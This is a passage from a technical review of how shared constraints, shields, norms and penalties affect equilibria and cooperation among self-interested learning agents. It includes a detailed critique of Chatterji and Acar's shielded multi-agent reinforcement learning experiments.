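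Ba and Pang study a different substitute, a penalty that applies only when the players break the limit. Suppose each firm pays a fine for every unit by which total output exceeds 54. A firm then keeps to the cap if the fine per unit is at least its shadow price. More unequal splits need a higher fine. A fine of 54 sustains every split. A fine of 30 sustains only those in which both firms make at least 24 units, which are exactly the splits that leave neither firm worse off than with no rule. A fine below 27 sustains none, because in every split at least one firm's shadow price is 27 or more.

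Ramirez and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties doesn't apply to this kind of fine, because it is charged only on the amount over the limit. The fine has to be large enough, but its exact size doesn't matter beyond that.

### Should shadow prices be equal?

A generalized Nash equilibrium in which all players have the same shadow price is called a variational equilibrium. In the duopoly, (27, 27) is the only one. Li and Pavel (2024), in *Passivity-based Gradient-Play Dynamics for Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, write the equilibrium conditions with a separate shadow price for each player, then look only for solutions in which these prices are equal. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour also look for variational equilibria, which they say have economic merit. Ba and Pang accept that variational equilibria are easier to compute, but doubt that they always have a clear advantage over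 other generalized Nash equilibria.

Their doubt seems justified here. Rationality is no reason to prefer the equal split, because at (40, 14) neither firm can gain by any change of its own that the cap allows. Efficiency is no reason either, because the firms' combined profit is the same at every split. Moving from (40, 14) to (27, 27) only transfers 702 in profit from the first firm to the second.

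The split at which the shadow prices are equal also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. Suppose both firms use learning algorithms, and the first firm's algorithm gets one point of reward per dollar of profit while the second's gets two. This changes neither firm's best choices, so the equilibria stay the same. But the second firm's shadow price doubles at every split, and the two prices are now equal at (18, 36). Selecting the equal-price outcome therefore involves deciding how to compare one player's gains with another's. Money provides a common scale for firms, but the scale of a learning agent's reward is often arbitrary.

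Even with a common scale, equal prices needn't mean equal shares. If each unit costs the first firm 12 to make and the second firm 30, both firms have a shadow price of 18 when the first makes 36 units and the second makes 18. An authority that charges everyone the same price favours the cheaper producer, while one that wants equal shares has to accept unequal shadow prices. Either approach can be defended as fair, and the joint cap allows both.

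### Norms instead of prices

Richter and Rubinstein (2020), in *The permissible and the forbidden*, propose another way to divide something scarce, using a norm that limits what each person may take instead of prices or an authority. In one example, a family of n shares a pie, and everyone wants as much as possible. If the norm lets each person take more than 1/n, the pie runs out. If it allows less than 1/n, some is left over and the family can relax the norm. The stable norm allows exactly 1/n.

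In general, their equilibrium consists of a set of permitted alternatives, the same for everybody, and each person's choice from it. Each person chooses their favourite, the choices are feasible together, and no larger set would meet both conditions. Where the alternatives are quantities, the set must also have no gaps, to keep the norm simple. For example, a driver who may go at 40 or 80 miles per hour may also go at any speed in between.

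Richter and Rubinstein assume that people care only about their own alternative, which isn't true of competing firms. But the idea carries over to the duopoly. If total output must not exceed 54, the largest gap-free set of outputs that both firms can share runs from 0 to 27. This range gives the separate caps discussed earlier, and each firm produces 27.

The split (40, 14) can't occur under a norm like this. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the firm making 14 considers only what its rival has left. Under Richter and Rubinstein's norm, it considers everything permitted, including the 40 its rival makes. For the same reason, nobody in their equilibria prefers another person's choice to their own.

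This equality can be inefficient. Suppose two people each need a house, both like house a best, and only one can have it. If a is permitted, both choose it, so the norm has to forbid it. In Richter and Rubinstein's example, the two people disagree about which house is second best, so each gets their second choice and house a stays empty. If they agreed on the whole ranking, both would choose the same house from any permitted set, and no equilibrium would exist. Richter and Rubinstein don't explain in general how a society would arrive at the right norm, although they describe such a process for several examples.

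### Games with no equilibrium

A game may also have no equilibrium when constraints hold players responsible for one another's behaviour. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* gives an example in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and want it to be as low as possible. Each player's constraint requires the other player's number to be at least 0.5.

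The numbers can represent the share of its waste that each factory filters, where each factory's licence is valid only if the other filters at least half. Both licences are valid when both factories filter half. But a factory that stops filtering saves money and endangers only the other's licence, so both want to stop. That would invalidate both licences, so the game has no equilibrium. If the constraint is shared, so that neither factory may take an action that invalidates either licence, neither can cut back from 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium.

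Debreu avoided such cases by assuming that each player has some permitted action, whatever the others do. Rosen instead assumed that the shared limit is convex, meaning that any average of two permitted joint actions is also permitted. Simple limits on probabilities can violate Rosen's condition. Suppose the probability that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma must be at most 1/4. If they defect independently with probabilities d and e, the limit is de ≤ 1/4. It permits (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1), but not their average, (5/8, 5/8). The 2025 existence proof covers this case, because it requires only that each player's permitted range be convex when the others' choices are fixed and that the boundary of the permitted region meet a further condition.

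The equilibria of this game resemble those of the duopoly. Each player defects as often as the limit allows, so every pair with de = 1/4 is an equilibrium. If both defect half the time, each gets 1.5 on average. If one always defects and the other does so a quarter of the time, the first gets 2.5 and the second gets 0.25. The limit leaves the second player worse off, since it would get 1 from mutual defection without the limit.

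### Coordinating by signal

Random signals can make an unequal division fair on average. In the duopoly, a coin toss could decide which firm makes all 54 units each year, and each firm would then expect 1,458. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive signals of this kind and no player gains by responding to them differently. Boufous and colleagues add shared constraints to this idea. In their example, two drivers meet at a crossing with a traffic light, and each gets 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −1 for a crash. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other with equal probability, and the constraint forbids both going and both waiting. "Go on green" and "go on red" are both equilibria, and the constraint alone doesn't determine which one the drivers follow.

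Boufous and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the permitted probability distributions over joint actions form a compact and convex set. They suggest that a designer could use such constraints to guarantee a minimum level of social welfare. But a shared constraint can also preserve bad outcomes, because it blocks any move that would break it, including moves towards safer behaviour. In one constrained equilibrium of their version of Chicken, the players crash a third of the time and each get an average payoff of 4.33. Either player would get 4.67 by always giving way, but the constraint forbids that change. Without the constraint, the players could get 6 each in the game's mixed equilibrium.

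### Learning under a shared limit

A constrained Markov game extends the earlier budget on expected cost to several agents. Each agent has its own limit, but its costs can depend on everyone's actions. Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually assume Slater's condition, which *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) explains as requiring that each player can satisfy its own constraints whatever policies the others use. This is a strong assumption for safety, because even a careful driver can't guarantee avoiding a collision with another driver who is determined to cause one.

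*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) noted that learning algorithms for agents with conflicting rewards had been designed mainly for unconstrained games. Maddux (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems under Constraints and Welfare Objectives*, gives conditions under which constrained correlated equilibria exist in Markov games, but these conditions do not establish that agents can learn the equilibria.

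Most work in deep reinforcement learning has dealt with teams. In 2023, Gu and colleagues introduced multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), in which each agent makes small changes to its policy that should raise the team's reward while keeping costs within their limits. Their related method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses Lagrange multipliers instead. Li and Azizan say in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) that the theory behind these methods guarantees improvement at each step but not convergence.

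Li and Azizan prove that their training method converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium if all agents share one reward, there are finitely many states and actions, and every calculation is exact. Each agent learns a safety policy, which only tries to avoid violations, and a task policy, which pursues reward. The safety policies identify a set of states from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely. Inside that set, the agents take turns improving their task policies, and each may choose only actions that keep the group in the set. Outside it, they all follow their safety policies.

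The version with neural networks loses the strict guarantee. Li and Azizan tested it on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. All the agents controlling a robot were rewarded for moving it forward. The method earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations. These tests show that agents can coordinate under a shared limit, but the agents had no conflict of interest.

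The proof doesn't extend to conflicting rewards, because it relies on each agent's update never lowering the common reward. In the duopoly, one firm's gain can be the other's loss. Suppose both firms start at zero and take turns choosing their best permitted output. The first firm produces all 54 units the limit allows, so the second can produce nothing, and the process has already reached an equilibrium. This outcome is consistent with Li and Azizan's proof that their updates always leave each agent at least one permitted action, because producing nothing is a permitted action.

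Two of the proofs do cover separate payoffs. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's players observe only their own costs and how far they are from the limit, and still converge to the variational equilibrium. The proof requires linear limits and a condition called strong monotonicity, which the duopoly meets. But the players may break the limit while they learn, because they explore at random.

If the players start within the limit, the algorithm in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* keeps them within it throughout. It adds the same bonus to every player's payoff, proportional to the logarithm of the room left under the limit, so the bonus falls more and more steeply as the players approach the limit. In the duopoly, using the same bonus for both firms amounts to choosing equal shadow prices, so the firms have the same incentive to hold back and end up close to (27,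 27).

Its guarantee covers potential games, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own action. Players in such games can still have conflicting interests, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper reports tests of the algorithm on a two-player game with a common reward and on a routing game in which five players with separate payoffs send traffic over links of limited capacity. In both games the players converged without breaking the limits, but they had exact information about how small changes in their actions would affect their payoffs.

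## What have experiments with constrained learning agents found?

Chatterji and Acar (preprint 2024, ECAI 2025) ran the most direct test of whether constraints make self-interested learners cooperate. Each agent learned from its own reward, unlike the robots in Li and Azizan's tests, which shared one. Shielded agents cooperated far more than unshielded ones in the Stag Hunt and several related games. However, many of the shields left the agents little or no choice, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear.

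### How a probabilistic logic shield works

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed this kind of shield for single agents. A conventional shield treats every action as either safe or unsafe. This one uses the probability that an action a is safe in state s, and converts the agent's own policy π (the base policy) into a shielded policy π⁺:

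$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}\;\pi(a\mid s).$$

The denominator is the chance that an action drawn from the base policy is safe. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose an agent hunts stag 20% of the time under its base policy, and the designer rates stag as certainly safe and hare as safe with probability 0.25.

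| | Base probability | Safety | Product | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Hare** | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.4, which is the safety of the base policy. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives the shielded probabilities. The shielded policy has a safety of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as its base policy in every state. The guarantee is probabilistic, so individual steps can still be unsafe, and the agent in the example still hunts hare half the time. The guarantee also depends on the designer's safety model. In single-agent tests on three simple games, even with perfect sensors, the method only roughly halved violations compared with an unshielded learner. In one game, car racing, the sensors couldn't register the car's inertia.

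A short program of logical rules computes the safety probabilities from the agent's action probabilities and sensor readings. In Yang and colleagues' driving example, a sensor reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The simplest program for the Stag Hunt has two rules: hunting hare is unsafe, and anything that is not unsafe is safe.

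During training, the agent tries to raise the return of its shielded policy, J(π⁺), plus a safety term:

$$J(\pi^{+})+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\pi^{+}}(\text{safe}\mid s)\big].$$

The logarithm is zero for a completely safe policy and becomes more negative as safety falls. The coefficient α weights this term, and Chatterji and Acar set α to 1 in all their multi-agent experiments. They used the objective with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and added a similar safety term to Q-learning. Each shielded agent has its own shield.

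When a shield only makes an action less likely, a learner can work around it. Suppose a shield for the Prisoner's Dilemma rates cooperating as safe and defecting as safe with probability 0.25. An agent whose base policy cooperates 1% of the time will cooperate only about 4% of the time after shielding. Only the safety term then discourages defection, and it acts as a penalty that larger payoffs can outweigh. With the payoffs used earlier and α = 1, the agent maximizes its objective by cooperating two thirds of the time. If every payoff grows tenfold, it does best by never cooperating. A shield that rates defection as completely unsafe prevents this by removing the agent's choice.

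### Stag Hunt and Centipede

In Chatterji and Acar's Stag Hunt, two players get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag 60% of the time and gets 2.6 on average. It follows that when only one player hunts stag, that player gets −1 and the other gets 3. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag earns an average of 2 and hunting hare 2.5, so learners that start out random should drift to hare. The table shows averages over the last 50 training episodes. Chatterji and Acar used five random seeds, although the captions of some grid-world training curves give three.

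| Shield | Reward per step | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Pure (never hunt hare) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed (60% stag, 40% hare) | 2.57 | 0.58 |

With the pure shield, the players get 5 each whether or not they learn anything, because the ban leaves them only one action.

The mixed shield leaves both actions available, so its result could be more informative. Its target is hard to maintain, because if one player hunts stag slightly more than 60% of the time, the other does best by always hunting stag, and if slightly less, by always hunting hare. The agents came close to the target on average, but their rewards varied a lot between runs.

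The published rule for this shield doesn't explain the result, though. It compares how often each action appears in an agent's last 50 actions with the target frequency, and lowers that action's safety in proportion to the gap. With two actions, both gaps are always the same size. For example, an agent that has hunted stag 40% of the time is 20 points below the target for stag and 20 points above the target for hare. Both actions then have a safety of 0.8, so the reweighting leaves the policy unchanged. The software presumably uses a different rule, perhaps one that penalises only the overused action.

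In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. The pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 whenever a player continues. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If nobody stops for 50 rounds, they split the pot equally. In the standard analysis, the first player stops at once because each player expects the other to stop at the next turn.

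Shielded agents always received the full 100.5. Unshielded PPO agents averaged about 42, but results varied widely between runs. Unshielded Q-learners averaged about 35 or about 2 during training, depending on how they explored. When two agents act at random, both continue in the first round only a quarter of the time, so they rarely reach the largest pots.

The shield again permits only one action. This version of the game is also less of a dilemma than the standard analysis suggests. A final share of 100.5 means the pot reaches 201, so the last player to move faces a pot of 199. Stopping there gives that player 199/2 + 1 = 100.5, the same as continuing, and stopping earlier gives less. If one player always continues, the other can't gain by stopping. Mutual continuation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the shield's role here is to select it. This may also be why some unshielded pairs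 learned to play to the end.

### Public goods games

Chatterji and Acar's two-player public goods game draws a new multiplication factor each round from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The players see the factor before they choose. A player gains from contributing only when the factor exceeds 2, but the pair gains whenever it exceeds 1.

The shield estimates the average factor from past rounds. It steers agents to contribute if the estimate is at least 1 and to keep their money otherwise, and it steers them less strongly when the current factor is unusual. When the average is between 1 and 2, the equilibrium of the average game is for agents to keep their money. The shield therefore pushes them away from the equilibrium in this range, not towards it as Chatterji and Acar say, and cooperation needs ongoing enforcement.

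Shielded agents cooperated more steadily than unshielded ones, and their rewards matched or exceeded the baseline in most settings. The table shows why we should not expect large gains. It gives a player's expected reward per round when the average factor is 1.5, each player has 2 coins and both follow the same rule.

| Rule for both players | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always contribute | 3.00 |
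| Contribute when the factor exceeds 2 | 3.01 |
| Contribute when the factor exceeds 1 | 3.40 |

Players who always contribute do no better than selfish players who respond to each factor, because they waste money in rounds where the factor is below 1. The actual shield weakens in unusual rounds, so its agents can do better than players who always contribute. Still, cooperation in this game can rise a great deal with almost no gain in welfare. When the average factor was 0.5, the shielded agents learned to defect and earned slightly less than the baseline, because they missed the occasional profitable round.

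In a second experiment with five players, Chatterji and Acar varied how many had a shield that forced them to contribute. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, adding shielded players raised both cooperation and average reward. When the average factor was 0.5, it still raised cooperation but lowered average reward, because every coin in the pot lost half its value.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If the factor is 2.5, each coin a shielded agent must contribute adds 1.5 coins to the group's total, whatever the other agents learn.

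### The grid-world Stag Hunt

In the most complex experiment, two agents move around a grid of 25 squares for 200 steps. An agent gets a reward of 2 for harvesting a plant. Each agent gets 10 for catching the stag if both reach it at the same time, but an agent that tries alone loses 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) introduced the original game in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, and Chatterji and Acar built their own version from the published description.

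They compared two shields. The strong shield has three rules:

- If the stag isn't adjacent, move towards it.
- If the stag is adjacent but the other agent isn't next to it, wait.
- If both agents are next to the stag, hunt it.

The weak shield has only the last rule.

| Shield | Plants | Stags | Failed solo hunts | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 0.09 | 5.50 | 13.71 |
| Weak | 18.73 | 12.80 | 14.25 | 68.48 |
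| Strong | 11.33 | 77.32 | 11.07 | 386.86 |

These rewards add up only if the stag column counts each successful hunt twice, once for each hunter. Agents with the strong shield therefore made about 39 joint hunts per episode, and agents with the weak shield about 6.

The strong shield is close to a complete strategy for hunting stag. It covers the approach, the wait and the attack, so the agents decide little besides their route. The large reward shows that the designers wrote a good strategy and the agents mostly followed it.

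The weak shield is a better test, because agents can avoid the stag for the whole episode without breaking the rule. They still earned five times as much as unshielded agents, which is probably the study's best evidence that a constraint can improve cooperation while leaving agents a real choice. But some of the hunts were forced, because the shield pushes both agents to attack whenever they are next to the stag. Counting how often each agent approached the stag voluntarily would show how much they had learned. The agents also harvested as many plants as before, and more than half of their attempts to hunt the stag failed.

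### Do shielded agents influence unshielded ones?

Chatterji and Acar also studied partial coverage, where only some of the agents have constraints. In this setting, the design of the learning system affects the results. A PPO agent has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates future reward. They compared groups in which agents shared neither network, only the critic, or both.

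Cooperation spread most when the agents shared both networks. In the five-player grid world, groups that shared both did much better than the others with only two shielded agents. Sharing alone didn't produce this effect. When Chatterji and Acar compared fully shielded and fully unshielded groups, the unshielded groups that shared both networks did worst of all.

Agents that share an actor use the same policy network and differ only in whether they have a shield. Training on the shielded agents' experience can therefore lead the unshielded agents to cooperate, even if cooperating is bad for them. This seems to have happened in the public goods game with an average factor of 0.5, where groups with a shared actor cooperated most although contributing lowered the agents' own rewards. An agent with a separate network would have learned to keep its money.

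This mechanism doesn't apply to agents with independent owners. A trading firm wouldn't let a competitor's training runs change its model, particularly if the changes made the model less profitable. The shared-network results are more relevant to a single company that runs many copies of one agent, but that company could simply shield every copy.

Cooperation can also spread without shared networks if agents benefit from joining in, as they do in a Stag Hunt once a partner reliably hunts stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar effect when they made one agent prosocial by rewarding it for its partner's success as well as its own. This helped both agents coordinate on the better outcome.

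In Chatterji and Acar's grid world, the number of stags caught rose with the number of shielded agents even when every agent had its own networks. But two shielded agents can catch a stag together, so the total doesn't show whether unshielded agents changed their behaviour. In the five-player public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff when the multiplication factor is between 1 and 5.

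### Other experiments with conflicting rewards

No one seems to have independently replicated these results, and most recent experiments on constrained learners use agents whose interests do not conflict. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives all agents a single team reward, as earlier work did. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) adds a single cost budget for the whole team. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 15 variants of its algorithms in six cooperative environments. These studies address how agents can coordinate safely when they have no incentive to defect.

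The routing experiment in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* gave players separate payoffs but didn't test whether the constraints make them cooperate. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) penalises strategic agents for three kinds of failure, which changes the objective without forbidding anything.

Future experiments also need more than one unconstrained baseline. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trained agents to harvest apples from a shared stock that could run out. PPO agents consistently overharvested and never recovered. Agents using a form of deep Q-learning also overharvested at first, but with much more training they gradually learned to avoid depleting the stock. Chatterji and Acar used only PPO as a baseline, except in Centipede, where they also tested Q-learning. Some of the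 gap between their shielded and unshielded agents may therefore reflect the choice of algorithm or the length of training.

### What would happen without the shield?

Chatterji and Acar didn't remove the shields after training, so their results can't show whether the agents learned to cooperate or cooperated only because of the shields.

Earlier work gives reasons to expect the second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) warns that when a shield replaces unsafe actions, the agent's final policy may still contain them, so the shield has to stay on. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the video game Snake. Agents trained with a shield and then run without it for 1,000 games did worse than an agent that had never had one, even when they had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via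 Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found, by suddenly switching the shield off, that agents had come to rely on it too much. It proposes phasing the shield out so that agents gradually experience the consequences of their unsafe choices.

Yang and colleagues' method trains the base policy through the shield, but with a strict shield and two actions, this doesn't teach the base policy to hunt stag. If the base policy hunts stag with probability x and hare has a safety of 0, the shielded probability of stag is x/x = 1 for any positive x. Changing x affects neither the reward nor the safety term, so the agent gets no learning signal. Its base policy would stay near its starting point of hunting stag about half the time, which is too little to stop both agents drifting back to hare once the shield is removed.

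A softer shield could work better. If the shield gives hare a safety of 0.25, an agent whose base policy chooses stag half the time hunts stag 0.5/0.625 = 80% of the time after shielding. Its partner then earns more by hunting stag than hare, and the same is true in reverse, so both agents' base policies shift towards stag. Once both base policies choose stag more than 60% of the time, the designer can remove the shields without the agents going back to hare.

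Chatterji and Acar write that their agents still receive a learning signal from a shield that permits only one action. The formula gives no such signal, but their software may calculate the safety term from the base policy, in which case agents could learn to hunt stag even under a strict shield. To settle this, an experimenter could remove the shields and run the trained policies without further learning, then let the agents resume training on their own rewards.

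| Right after removal | After further training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Cooperation | The agents learned to cooperate, and their own rewards sustain it |
| Cooperation | Defection | The agents learned to cooperate, but the game rewards defection |
| Defection | Cooperation | The agents' own rewards lead them to cooperate, so the shield may have been unnecessary |
| Defection | Defection | The agents cooperated only because of the shield |

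*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) reports a similar test that used incentives instead of shields. An extra agent learned to reward and punish two players so that they would cooperate. After 4,000 episodes, the experimenters switched it off and trained the players for another 4,000. Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken one or both players went back to defecting.

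Shields would probably produce the same pattern. In both versions of the Stag Hunt and in Chatterji and Acar's Centipede game, cooperation could continue after the shield is removed if the base policies had learned to cooperate. In the public goods game with an average factor of 1.5, cooperation should break down in most rounds, because the agents can see the factor and contributing benefits them only when it exceeds 2.

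## Why would self-interested agents accept and keep the constraints?

In the experiments above, the researchers decided which agents had shields, and the agents couldn't remove them. Outside the laboratory, an agent's owner has a reason to switch off a constraint if they would earn more without it. A constraint therefore lasts only if the owner wouldn't gain by breaking it, or if someone can detect a breach and punish it.

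Early work on the subject did not address this question. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that software agents written by different programmers should follow social laws. A social law is a set of restrictions on all agents' actions, chosen so that each can pursue its own goals without blocking the others. For example, if every mobile robot in a building keeps to the right, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every programmer obeys the law and can rely on the others to obey it too. This assumption is harmless for a keep-right rule, since a robot on the wrong side risks a crash itself, but it is much less plausible for a ban on defecting, because an agent can gain by defecting.

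### Stable social laws

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, drops the assumption that agents obey the law and asks when two agents would keep it out of self-interest. Each agent is cautious and chooses the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest.

The designer chooses a target payoff t and a law that allows each agent some actions and forbids the rest. The law can then have three properties:

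- It is useful if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees it at least t, as long as the other agent obeys.
- A useful law is quasi-stable if no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than its best allowed action does, again as long as the other agent obeys.
- A quasi-stable law is stable if all of an agent's allowed actions guarantee it the same payoff, so that it has no reason to ignore any of them.

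In the Stag Hunt, a ban on hunting hare is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a ban on defecting is useful for a target of 2, but it is not quasi-stable because a player can guarantee itself more by defecting against a partner who obeys the ban.

A convention is a law that leaves each agent exactly one action. Tennenholtz proves that some games have a stable law but no stable convention. In the example, two investors can each put their money into A, B, C or D. The payoffs below fit the description.

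| Own investment | Other invests in A | Other invests in B |
|---|---|---|
| **A or B** | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 |

If a convention tells the other investor to choose A, an investor can get 2 by switching to D. If it tells the other to choose B, the investor can get 2 by switching to C. A law that only forbids C and D removes this opportunity, because the investor doesn't know whether the other will choose A or B and so can't tell which forbidden option would yield 2. Either allowed option guarantees at least 1, while a forbidden one guarantees only 0.

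The result depends heavily on the agents' caution. Reinforcement learners usually maximise their average payoff. If the other investor chooses A with probability p, investing in D brings 2p on average, which exceeds 1 when p is above one half. A learner that notices its partner slightly prefers A will therefore break the law. Harsher losses would give agents less reason to do so. If a wrong guess lost 1 instead of paying 0, breaking the law would raise the average payoff only when the partner chose one option more than two thirds of the time.

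Some games have no stable law. Suppose two players each choose A or B. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to differ from the first, and no two payoffs are equal. Whichever pair of actions a convention prescribes, one player gains by switching. Allowing a player both actions doesn't work either, because one action guarantees a higher payoff than the other. Even where stable laws exist, they can be hard to find. Tennenholtz proves that the general problem of finding one is NP-complete.

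In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012) suggest that agents might also accept a law because it changes little. Their simplest measure of change counts the moves that a law forbids. They argue for this idea by analogy with human societies and don't test it. The count is also a poor predictor of whether agents will be tempted to break the law. Banning hare in a stag hunt and banning defection in a prisoner's dilemma each remove one action, but agents have a reason to break only the second ban.

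### When only some agents are constrained

Stability concerns whether an agent would break a law that everyone else obeys. When constraints cover only some agents, an owner may face the harder choice of whether to adopt one that many others haven't.

In a public goods game with five players, one coin each and a multiplication factor of 2.5, every coin in the pot returns half a coin to each player. If a constraint forces k players to contribute and the rest keep their coins, each contributor ends up with 0.5k coins and each free-rider with 0.5k + 1.

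| Constrained players | Each contributor | Each free-rider | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 12.5 |

Compared with universal defection, a single constrained player is worse off, two break even, and three are better off. But a free-rider never gains by joining, no matter how many others have joined, because each coin a player contributes returns only half a coin to that player. Any contributor would therefore gain half a coin by leaving.

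A conditional agreement can remove the temptation to leave. Suppose three of five owners agree that each is bound only while all three are. If one leaves, the other two stop contributing, and the leaver gets 1 instead of 1.5. The two outsiders get 2.5 each, the same as if all five contributed, so they have no reason to join. Every owner would rather be an outsider than one of the three, so they may all wait for someone else to form the group.

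Under an agreement among all five players, each would get 2.5. If one left and the other four then stopped contributing, everyone would get 1. The threat to stop isn't very credible, because the four would get 2 each by continuing. A player who expects them to continue can leave and get 3.

Free-riders also earn one coin more than contributors in every row of the table. If owners copy whichever agent earns most, they will copy the free-riders, even where contributors earn twice what they would if everyone defected. Chatterji and Acar's shared networks avoided this problem, but independent owners are unlikely to share theirs.

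### Making a breach unprofitable

Suppose a breach gains an agent g, inspectors detect it with probability p, and the penalty is F. An agent that cares only about its expected payoff keeps to the constraint if

$$pF > g.$$

In the public goods game above, a player who withholds a coin gains half a coin. To deter this when inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 coins, which is as much as a contributor can earn in a round when everyone cooperates. If the largest possible penalty is the withheld coin, inspectors have to catch more than half of all breaches.

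False accusations raise the penalty needed to deter breaches. If inspectors also punish compliant agents with probability q, complying only lowers the chance of a penalty from p to q, so the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 coins. At that level, compliant agents lose an average of about 0.17 coins per round for breaches they didn't commit.

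Like the fine on defection, the penalty has to grow with the stakes, because an agent that stands to gain more than the expected penalty, pF, will break the rule.

### Who pays for punishment?

Agents that police one another face a further dilemma. Punishing a defector takes effort, and everyone benefits from the deterrent, so each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built learning agents that fine defectors at their own expense. In a public goods game with n players who each hold e coins, a multiplication factor r and a fine of δ from each other player, they calculate that contributing beats keeping the money when

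$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta > 0.$$

With five players, one coin each and a factor of 3, the fine has to exceed 0.1. The cost of punishing others doesn't affect this threshold, because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. In training, the agents needed larger fines. A fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost up to 1.4, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when the cost was at most 0.4.

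Each agent has a second network that learns which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most, and the agent treats those actions as defection. In the Coin Game, where two agents can take coins meant for each other, replacing this network with an untrained one cut the pair's total reward from 24.6 to almost zero. However, the network measures harm to the punishing agent, not whether the other agent broke an agreed rule, so in a richer setting an agent that reached a scarce resource first might look like a defector.

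Tang and colleagues' agents also don't choose whether to punish. A formula determines this, and the agents learn only how to play the game. The experiments therefore show what happens once everyone has committed to punishing, but not why an owner would install the formula instead of leaving punishment to others. When the researchers let ordinary learning agents decide when to punish, cooperation often failed to emerge.

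Under the formula, an agent punishes an opponent less often if past punishment hasn't reduced that opponent's defections. This made almost no difference among agents that all used the method, because few defections remained to punish. Against an opponent programmed always to defect, it spared the punisher substantial losses from punishment that didn't work.

It also rewards stubbornness, because the probability of punishing an opponent that never improves falls towards zero. In the public goods game, four punishers who each fine 0.7 deter a free-rider only while that probability stays above one seventh. An agent patient enough to accept the early fines could then free-ride with almost no risk of punishment.

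Exclusion has a different drawback, since it takes useful members away from the group. *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)* simulated 90 agents that fight a series of enemies over 60 levels and share the weapons they capture. An agent that breaks an agreement to fight loses access to new weapons for some number of levels. When exclusion was short, weapons went to agents that didn't use them. When it was long, too many agents had no weapons, and the whole group died earlier.

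Groups with fixed-length exclusions got furthest when each exclusion lasted about four levels. The researchers also tried graduated sanctions, an idea from Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources, in which each repeated offence makes the exclusion one level longer. Groups with graduated sanctions did well even when the maximum length was very high, because few agents reached it. Fixed sanctions of the best length did just as well, so graduation mainly helps a designer who doesn't know that length in advance. Blackledge and colleagues attribute most of their results to which agents ended up holding the weapons, so the simulation is weak evidence that sanctions deter anyone.

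### Cooperation exposes an agent to exploitation

An owner who wants to cooperate may still reject a constraint because unconstrained agents could exploit their agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can't defect gets 0 in every round against a defector, when it could get 1 by defecting too.

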